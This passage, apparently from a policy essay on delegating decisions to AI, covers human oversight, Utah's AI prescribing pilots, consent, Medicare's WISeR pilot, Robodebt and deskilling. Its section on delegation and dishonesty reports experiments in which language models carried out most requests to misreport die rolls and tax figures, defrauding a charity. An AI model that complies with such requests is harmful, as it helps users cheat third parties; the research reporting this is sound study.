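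*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, by Zerilli and colleagues, takes a stricter view. The *control problem* is the danger that people who supervise a computer become complacent or rely on it too much. Because of it, the paper argues that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. Many organisations instead treat a human checker as a reason to accept a mediocre system. A system that is right 19 times in 20 may be the worst to supervise, because it is reliable enough that the checker's attention wanders but still makes mistakes the checker needs to catch.

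Emanuel and his co-authors worry that people checking an AI system will interfere too much, while Zerilli and colleagues worry that they will interfere too little. Both may be right about the same doctor, who overrules the AI in her own specialty but accepts its output without checking at the end of a long shift. Either way, a system for high-stakes work should perform well enough without relying on her to correct it.

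Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many that help to decide claims for public benefits or assist judges, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, so the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, although two people must confirm a match for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces. By this standard, Dr Reid's power to reverse a refusal wasn't enough, because she couldn't interpret the software's output without the scan.

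The Act originally required most high-risk systems to follow these rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as deciding benefits and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation should therefore check which date applies to its system before relying on the article, though it has good reason to meet the standard anyway.

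### Widening authority in stages

An organisation can check an AI system's work closely at first and reduce the checks later. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients answer questions and upload photographs of their faces, and any case that needs more than a cream or other topical treatment goes to a clinician. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how doctors' checks become lighter. The right-hand column applies the 3/*n* rule for a run of cases without a serious failure.

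| Patients | What doctors check | Serious failure rate that a clean run could still hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Up to 3 in 100 |
| Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Up to 6 in 1,000 |
| Everyone after that | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person | Depends on how many patients there are |

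To move on, the company needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It must also spend at least four weeks with the first group and eight with the next.

If none of the first 100 patients is harmed, that will be only weak evidence that the AI is safe, because two doctors will have stopped most of the dangerous prescriptions before anyone could use them. The rate at which doctors agree with the AI is more informative, but even if they agree with 95 prescriptions out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10 percent. The target also gives a disagreement over the strength of a cream the same weight as a missed skin cancer, so the state needs to know what the disagreements were about.

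Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is far more than the number of supervised patients in the pilot, but patients who photograph themselves at home may be harder to assess than stored cases.

Reviewing only a sample could let a rare failure go unnoticed. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is dangerously wrong. The monthly sample has a one in ten chance of including it. Over a year there would be 12 such prescriptions, and the chance that the samples miss them all is 0.9¹², or 28 percent. Doctors will also see every reported side effect, which should catch many of these cases. But if the AI mistakes a growth for a spot, the patient may have no side effect to report.

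Utah has already had to correct a similar problem in an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At first the AI could start issuing renewals without a doctor's approval after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. Utah now requires 250 for each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a good record with blood pressure tablets no longer allows the AI to renew antidepressants without approval. However, an AI that makes no errors in 250 prescriptions could still have a failure rate of 12 in 1,000.

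The renewal pilot also raised the question of who can stop a system. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had not taken part in making the agreement, wrote to the state and strongly recommended suspending the pilot at once, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the immediate danger, but it didn't settle whether the people who know most about unsafe prescribing should be able to do more than recommend. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office to discuss proposals.

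Utah's arrangements for responsibility are mostly sensible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and limits the AI to the work in the company's proposal. The state also requires companies to insure themselves or hold malpractice cover that includes AI. But every prescription goes out under the name and licence of a human doctor, which is fair only while doctors approve each one. Once they review one in ten, most prescriptions will carry the name of a doctor who has never looked at them, and the state should make sure that doctor isn't blamed for them.

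### Deciding in advance when to withdraw it

Utah's AI office can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, which is the power Kuflik insists on. Before an organisation comes to depend on a system, it also needs to decide when it will use that power. By the time errors rise, it may have cut staff and promised savings, and there will usually be some explanation for one bad month. The office has a good rule of this kind for widening authority: a company that misses a benchmark doesn't move on.

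A rule for withdrawing a system has to allow for chance variation in the number of errors found. Suppose the benefits office accepted its software at an error rate of 4 percent, and experts recheck 200 randomly chosen decisions each month. They should expect about 8 errors, but will sometimes find 10 or 11 even when the error rate hasn't changed. If the office suspends the software whenever they find 15 or more in a month, it will do so needlessly about once in five years. If the error rate doubles to 8 percent, the experts have a 64 percent chance of finding 15 or more in the first month, and an 87 percent chance of doing so within two months. An office that can't accept two months of doubled errors has to recheck more decisions.

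Some events should be enough on their own to suspend the software's authority. If it contributes to a death, the office should stop using it for such cases until someone understands why. If the developer replaces the underlying model, or the law or the people applying change, the old record no longer applies and the office should go back to checking every decision. A month without rechecks should also count against the software, because otherwise the office could keep it running by skipping them.

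Withdrawal can be partial. An office can withdraw the software's authority to refuse cases but let it keep approving the clear ones. The revised Doctronic contract did something similar when it removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and kept the rest of the list.

None of this is any use if nobody can take the work back. Suppose ten officials used to decide 2,000 claims a month and the office now employs two. If it suspends the software, they can decide 400, and the backlog will grow by 1,600 claims a month. A manager facing that will find reasons to keep the software on, even when the rule requires suspending it. Before cutting the eight posts, the office should work out how long claimants can wait and arrange for enough trained people to return within that time.

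The officials also have to remember how to decide a claim, so numbers aren't enough either. Kuflik warns that people who lose touch with the experience and insight behind a program become more fallible themselves. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could spot wrong scores partly because they had done the work without scores, which their successors may not have. The benefits office can have its officials decide some claims each week before they see the software's answer. This keeps them in practice and gives the office a current comparison of its staff and its software. Once or twice a year, the office can also switch the software off for a day to find out whether the officials manage without it.

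## Giving the people affected a say and a way to appeal

Switching off a faulty system protects future claimants but doesn't help those it has already refused. Mr Okafor's specialist got his refusal overturned, but too late to prevent the damage to his eye. People can have a say beforehand, by agreeing to let a machine treat them or judge their case, and afterwards, by contesting the result.

### What consent requires

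Suppose a clinic offers Ms Duarte, who has moderate depression, a course with a therapy chatbot. Her agreement means little unless she knows that she will be talking to a machine and whether a clinician will read the conversations, as in the Therabot trial. Mentioning this deep in the terms of service is not enough, because she is unlikely to read it there.

She also needs an alternative. Starting with the chatbot tonight is a real choice if she could instead see a human therapist in three weeks at the same price, but not if the wait is eleven months and the chatbot is all there is until then. The human option can be worse in some ways, since people reasonably give up some things for convenience, but not so much worse that hardly anyone who needs help could choose it. The clinic can check this by counting how many people asked for a therapist and gave up waiting.

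Finally, she has to be able to stop using the chatbot, complain, and have a person review what it told her. Nobody can foresee every way a system might fail, so agreeing to one is reasonable partly because you can object later.

A disability claimant usually can't freely consent to an automated decision, because she needs the money and can't take her claim to another office. If she ticks a box agreeing to one, that shows only that she wants her claim to go ahead. The office therefore can't rely on her consent, whether or not she has a right in principle to a human decision. It has to justify the software by its accuracy and speed, and by what she can do if it gets her claim wrong.

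### Machines for the poor, people for the rich

Human alternatives to AI systems cost money, so who gets one may depend on who can pay. A care company might keep human carers for residents who pay privately and use machines for those whose places the council funds. Even if the machines did every task equally well, the council-funded residents would lose the company and concern that only people can give. They might also wait longer for the machines to be repaired. If the families with the most influence never deal with the machines, most complaints will come from people whom managers find easy to ignore.

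The usual reply is that refusing AI systems may leave poorer people with nothing. Taking a chatbot away from a man who can't afford a therapist, because richer people have therapists, makes him worse off and helps nobody. This argument is convincing when AI adds to what people had, as in a village that has never had a doctor, but much less so when a care home replaces its night staff with AI, because those residents had people looking after them before.

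Many cases fall in between. A health authority may buy a chatbot for a district with no therapists and then stop trying to recruit any. This leaves patients better off this year but perhaps worse off in five years. The authority could guard against that by setting a date to reconsider the decision.

A rule that every patient must see a doctor first could also increase inequality. Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI alone to give better care than doctors in some areas of medicine. If that happens, the rule could make this care harder to get for the patients who can least afford an appointment. The unfairness lies in giving poorer people a worse service or no choice, which using AI may or may not do.

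### What people will accept

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies in which people disliked the idea of machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. Researchers have since tried to find out which objections would remain if the machines were better.

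Friis and Riley, in *Performance or Principle*, asked Americans about 940 occupations in a survey matched to the census, and collected 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation. People supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with AI as it was in 2025, and 58 percent if AI outperformed people at lower cost. They still opposed automating 12 percent, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, because they found it morally repugnant. For most jobs, then, people mainly doubted that AI was good enough. The jobs they wanted to protect tended to be better paid, so acting on their preferences could widen inequality among workers.

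People seem more flexible about judges. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that people saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could interpret. The gap came more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the judge understood the person's point of view. This fits poorly with Susienka's view that what a defendant loses is somebody who understands what the sentence will mean for him.

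*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports Chen and Tobia's later experiments, with 7,651 participants. The experiments described sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm and had the final say. The third arrangement closed the fairness gap even when the human barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly in some other groups.

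People can also choose one kind of decision-maker but later like another's decisions better. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing earnings, over 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, but they rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interests and their ideas of fairness.

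The Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 American adults about AI in health care. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, although more people expected AI to reduce medical mistakes (40 percent) than to increase them (27 percent). Seventy-nine percent wouldn't want to use a chatbot for mental health support. Pew asked these questions in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, when most respondents had never used such a system, so the answers are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current opinion.

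### How far attitudes are evidence

People's attitudes can affect how well a system works. A chatbot can't help patients who refuse to talk to it, and people who think a court is unfair may be less willing to obey it. What people want also partly determines what is good for them. If a frightened care home resident wants a person and gets a machine, the home can count that as a loss to her without needing a theory of care.

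They are much weaker evidence about whether a practice is wrong. Many people once found in vitro fertilisation repugnant, and most no longer do. The later court experiments also show that people can judge fairness by the wrong thing. Their participants might well have found Mr Okafor's refusal fair because Dr Reid made the final decision, even though her signature did not help him. If a health service used public approval as its test, it could therefore pass by hiring people to sign decisions.

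The objection to automated caregiving and therapy is more informative, because people still objected when told to suppose that the AI was better. If they really accepted that supposition, which is hard to do in a survey, their objection can't rest only on a belief that machines do the job badly. It fits the argument that consolation has to come from someone who can care. But the philosophers who make that argument probably started from the same intuition as the people surveyed, so the survey result isn't independent support for it.

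A national survey may also miss the people most affected. A healthy man of forty is a poor judge of what care home residents want, and staff can ask the residents themselves. Majority approval doesn't resolve an individual's complaint either. Even if nine in ten people were happy with automated sentencing, a defendant could still ask what entitled the court to use it on him.

### The law in December 2026

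Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are wide, because an organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

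In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the machine produces. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By similar reasoning, a health service couldn't easily avoid Article 22 by pointing to Dr Reid's signature. In February 2025, in a case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, the court ruled that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that a copy of the formula isn't enough.

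In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal may since have become law, so the current text is worth checking before relying on the article. Article 14 of the AI Act can't replace Article 22, because it gives powers to the people who oversee a system, not to those it affects.

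Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A disability claim would usually fall under these limits, although Parliament can authorise automation by law.

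Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when a decision has more serious effects. A federal department answers a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels. At Levels I and II, where the effects are small or moderate and people can usually reverse them, software may decide alone. At Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. At every level, the department has to tell people how they can challenge the result. The grading is reliable only if the department judges correctly which effects can be reversed. For example, a refusal of benefits may seem reversible because an office can correct it in an afternoon, but the office can't undo an eviction that the refusal has already caused.

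The United States has no general right of this kind, and states regulate AI therapy differently. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Illinois adopted much stricter rules in August 2025. Therapists there may use AI for paperwork and other support, but AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions, or produce treatment plans without a licensed professional's approval. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

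In Illinois, even a fully informed adult can't consent to AI therapy. This rule protects people in crisis, for whom no trial has shown chatbots to be safe. It also keeps products like Therabot from people with moderate depression who seem to benefit from them. General chatbots that nobody advertises as therapy probably remain legal, so some people may end up confiding in a system that nobody has tested for that purpose.

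### Medicare's pilot: refusals that patients can't yet appeal

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. For most treatments, doctors in traditional Medicare have never had to ask permission first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For more than a dozen treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, doctors there must either seek approval in advance or have their bills reviewed before Medicare pays. A technology company in each state uses AI to help assess the requests.

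BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle who climbed and hiked until a narrowing of his spine made it painful even to unload the dishwasher. His doctor recommended a minor operation that included a steroid injection, but the reviewers refused to approve the injection. His doctors sent more documents and asked twice more, and the reviewers refused both times. He learned that AI was involved only at the third refusal, and remembers thinking, "It's a bot?" He offered to pay for the injection himself, which could cost him $600, and had the operation. When the article appeared, he still didn't know whether he would have to pay.

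Under the rules, a bot can't have refused him. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. Virtix Health, which handles Washington, likewise states in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that its AI can only approve requests. But the company employs the clinicians, and they can refuse only advance approval. A doctor can still give the treatment, after warning the patient that Medicare may not cover it, and send in the bill. A separate Medicare contractor then formally decides whether to pay. In practice, the first refusal largely determines that decision. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, tells doctors that Medicare will deny the bill if they go ahead without approval. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which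 audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

Even insiders give different accounts of who makes the final decisions. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an engineer at one of the companies says that CMS employees do. Patients can't argue with the decision-maker unless they know who it is.

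The number of refusals is also unclear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records and reports that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in that period. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives a figure of 5,944 refusals by two companies, based on records from the same lawsuit. The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same refusals.

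According to figures in EFF's lawsuit, 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84 percent after human review. If those figures are right, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first. They were evidently doing more than signing off on the software's results, and the software alone would have been a very poor way to decide which requests to refuse. In Oklahoma, the company's chief executive told Think Global Health that 88 percent of requests get immediate approval. He also told BBC Science Focus that the AI is 88 percent accurate, but approval rate and accuracy are different measures, since a system that approved everything would have a 100 percent approval rate however many mistakes it made. Private Medicare Advantage plans approve over 92 percent of requests, but a lower rate in the pilot doesn't prove that its refusals are wrong, because CMS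 chose treatments it already suspected were overused.

When a patient is refused treatment, his doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. But a formal appeal has to wait until Medicare has denied a bill, according to National Law Review, so someone must first provide treatment that may never be paid for. A patient who can't risk 600 dollars may therefore never be able to appeal.

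CMS has published no overall results for appeals in the pilot. A worker at a Washington clinic told BBC Science Focus that every appeal the clinic had submitted had succeeded, but that is only one clinic. Medicare Advantage provides a rough comparison. Its plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to figures Terzo links to. For every 100 refusals, patients appealed about 10 and won about 8 of those appeals. Some of the 90 refusals that patients didn't appeal must have been wrong too, though probably a smaller share, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

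Unused appeals also weaken the companies' incentive to be careful. They earn a share of the savings, up to 20 percent according to Terzo, and CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* takes the payment back if a patient wins a claims appeal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses treatments costing 2,000 dollars each:

1. Its share of each saving is 400 dollars.
2. If patients appeal one refusal in ten and win four in five of those appeals, the company loses its payment in 8 percent of cases.
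3. It therefore keeps an average of 368 dollars per wrong refusal.
4. EFF found that poor quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 percent. Even the larger cut leaves about 331 dollars.

The calculation leaves out cases where a doctor resubmits a request and gets it approved, which earn the company nothing. CMS can also audit the companies and expel inaccurate ones. But the threat of losing appeals does little by itself when so few people appeal. CMS would have a better check if independent doctors reviewed a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone had complained.

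A patient also needs reasons and a prompt answer. CMS told Virtix, in letters that Hanson describes, that doctors had received blank or incomplete decision letters. It told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Virtix reports that it cut its average response time from almost nine days to about half a day by the eleventh week. But University of Washington Medicine said that approvals that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). The two figures may measure different things, because a hospital's wait can include several rounds of refusal and resubmission.

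Each round also burdens patients. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who used to drive two and a half hours each way for a quarterly spinal injection. The new paperwork required a second trip, so one injection meant ten hours of driving. When his clinic asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, he didn't go.

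The pilot is still running. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's attempt to cut off the pilot's funding stalled.

### Robodebt: having to disprove a debt

Magnuson was arguing for a treatment he hadn't yet received, while hundreds of thousands of people in Australia had to argue that they didn't owe the government money.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office holds a figure for the whole year. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, a computer divided the year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The method used simple division rather than AI, and it produced wrong fortnightly figures for anyone whose income was uneven.

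Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights, but averaging her earnings over the whole year gives her 1,000 dollars in each of them. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 in a fortnight, the computer calculates that she was overpaid 450 dollars each time. She gets a bill for 5,850 dollars, even though she owes nothing.

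Officials had previously checked such mismatches by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to go online and correct the figures herself, often with payslips or bank statements from years before, sometimes for jobs with employers that no longer existed. If she didn't reply, or had moved and never saw the letter, the department treated the average as her real income. It could then add a 10 percent fee and take the money from her tax refund.

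This reversed the burden of proof. The department had no evidence that she had earned anything while on benefits, but it made her prove that she hadn't. Because of this reversal, the department spent almost nothing to create each false debt, while disproving one took someone else days of work. People who are ill, badly organised or frightened of officials are likely to pay in that situation, so the number who paid was not evidence that the debts were real.

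People could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard first appeals about benefits, ruled in several cases that the department had to prove a debt and couldn't do so by averaging. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the department didn't challenge them before a higher body, which would have drawn attention to them. The department kept sending the same letters to everyone else, so the rulings helped only the few people who had appealed.

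That lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that her debt had no lawful basis. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. A royal commission (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars in compensation.

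A benefits office could avoid this by not collecting a disputed debt until a person has found evidence for it, and by treating each successful appeal as a sign of a possible fault in the software. If a claimant wins because the software ignored handwritten doctors' letters, the office can search for every other refused claim with such a letter on file. It should reopen those cases itself, including those of people who never complained.

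## What delegation does to those who hand work over

Suppose a care home has used sensors and a talking machine at night for three years, and the residents are safe and mostly calm. A carer who joined after the change has hardly ever had to sit with a frightened resident and work out what was wrong. When the system breaks down one night, she is worse at this than earlier carers were, and no test of the machine could have shown it. An organisation therefore has to consider separately how delegation affects the carers, professionals and officials who hand work over. Susienka fears for the dignity of a judge who delegates, but delegation may also have practical effects on how people behave and what they can still do.

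Delegation could change them quickly, by putting a machine between them and the people they affect, or slowly, through lack of practice.

### Moral distance and moral buffers

People often find it easier to treat someone badly when they don't have to see the result. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) calls this *moral distance*. It comes from distance in space, time or culture, and from bureaucracy, when hierarchy, complicated procedures or rigid principles separate people from the consequences of what they do.

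They argue that AI adds to both. Amazon, for example, has used an algorithm to rate its delivery drivers and fire them by email. A human manager might once have driven a van, would know what a low score means on a particular route, and would have to speak to the driver before dismissing him. Bureaucratic distance grows when staff treat the software as an authority and nobody is sure who is responsible for its decisions.

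*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a narrower idea, the *moral buffer*, which is a device or process that lets people distance themselves from their own actions. A computer display can do this by keeping the person affected out of sight, and an automated recommendation can do it by making the machine seem in charge. Cummings distinguishes this from moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of their own standards, but thinks a buffer can make disengagement easier. For example, an official is disengaging when she tells herself that a claimant is probably lying anyway, but a screen that shows only a risk score and a "confirm" button may let her act without needing an excuse.

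Cummings's main evidence comes from weapons and from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a researcher told people to give electric shocks to a "learner" played by an actor. About 35 percent refused when the learner was in another room, compared with 70 percent when he was close by and in view. This supports the claim about distance, but it doesn't show that software creates more distance than paperwork does. A benefits office that decides from files and sends refusals by post is already distant from its claimants. Software may add the feeling that something else made the decision.

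Villegas-Galaviz and Martin accept that distance can also make decisions more impartial. An official who never meets claimants, for example, can't favour the charming ones.

### Asking a machine to cheat

The strongest evidence that delegation changes behaviour comes from 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Participants privately observed ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one US cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Someone who reported honestly would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

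In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. The researchers varied how people gave the instructions:

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine, following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
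| A machine, learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| A machine, pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a machine used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

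Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has plainly asked for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to say what the machine should report. The researchers hadn't expected the drop to 75 percent under explicit rules, so delegating may make cheating somewhat easier even when people have to spell it out.

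In a further die-roll experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The researchers paid human agents to follow the instructions, but in this experiment and a similar one about tax, the agents complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat fully. The machines complied with about 95 percent of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60 percent in the tax task, where cheating took money from the Red Cross.

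The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old by late 2026, so an organisation should test its own system before assuming it would comply as readily. Warnings reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness.

The experiments involved small sums, and nobody followed the participants afterwards. They show that the way people delegate affects how honest they are at that moment, which is enough to concern an employer. A manager who would never write "refuse people who are entitled to the money" may readily tell the software to cut spending by a tenth. A human official given that target might object, and the office loses that safeguard when it automates her job.

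### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence on lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

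This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the adjustments missed.

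One of the study's figures makes this more plausible. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. AI usually raises detection, so either the doctors had lost a great deal of skill within three months or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse.

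Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
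| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, so the study doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

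*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a single centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that developers of the system were among the researchers. Skill loss among experienced doctors is therefore a real but unconfirmed possibility.

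Trainees may be at greater risk because they might never acquire the skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, where detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals that got the device. The accompanying editorial warned that the device might be a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until it is removed. The Norwegian trial can't show whether this happens, since even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

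Losing a skill counts against delegation only if somebody will still need it. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications.

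### Moral deskilling and practical wisdom

Somebody will always need moral judgement, if only to decide whether a system should keep its authority. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that machines could weaken it much as factory machinery made craftsmen's skills obsolete. In her view, good character depends on moral skills that people acquire through repeated practice. A carer with the best intentions may still need years to learn when help humiliates someone. If machines take over the situations in which people practise, the result may be *moral deskilling*, the loss of skill in moral perception and judgement. Vallor doesn't think this is inevitable, because technology can also give people more room to develop such skills.

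Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman make a related argument about *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a particular situation calls for. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The distinctive human activity is reasoning well, and practical wisdom is a crucial part of it.
2. People develop virtues by exercising such reasoning over time.
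3. Having and exercising virtues is part of what it means to live well.
4. So if machines gradually take over decisions such as whom to hire or lend to, people lose part of a good life.

On this argument, the loss would matter even if the machines never failed and nobody needed the skill again. But some of this work probably doesn't exercise practical wisdom. A loan officer who adds up points on a form uses very little of it, and she can still practise it with her family and friends. The argument is stronger for carers and judges, because much more of their work is judgement.

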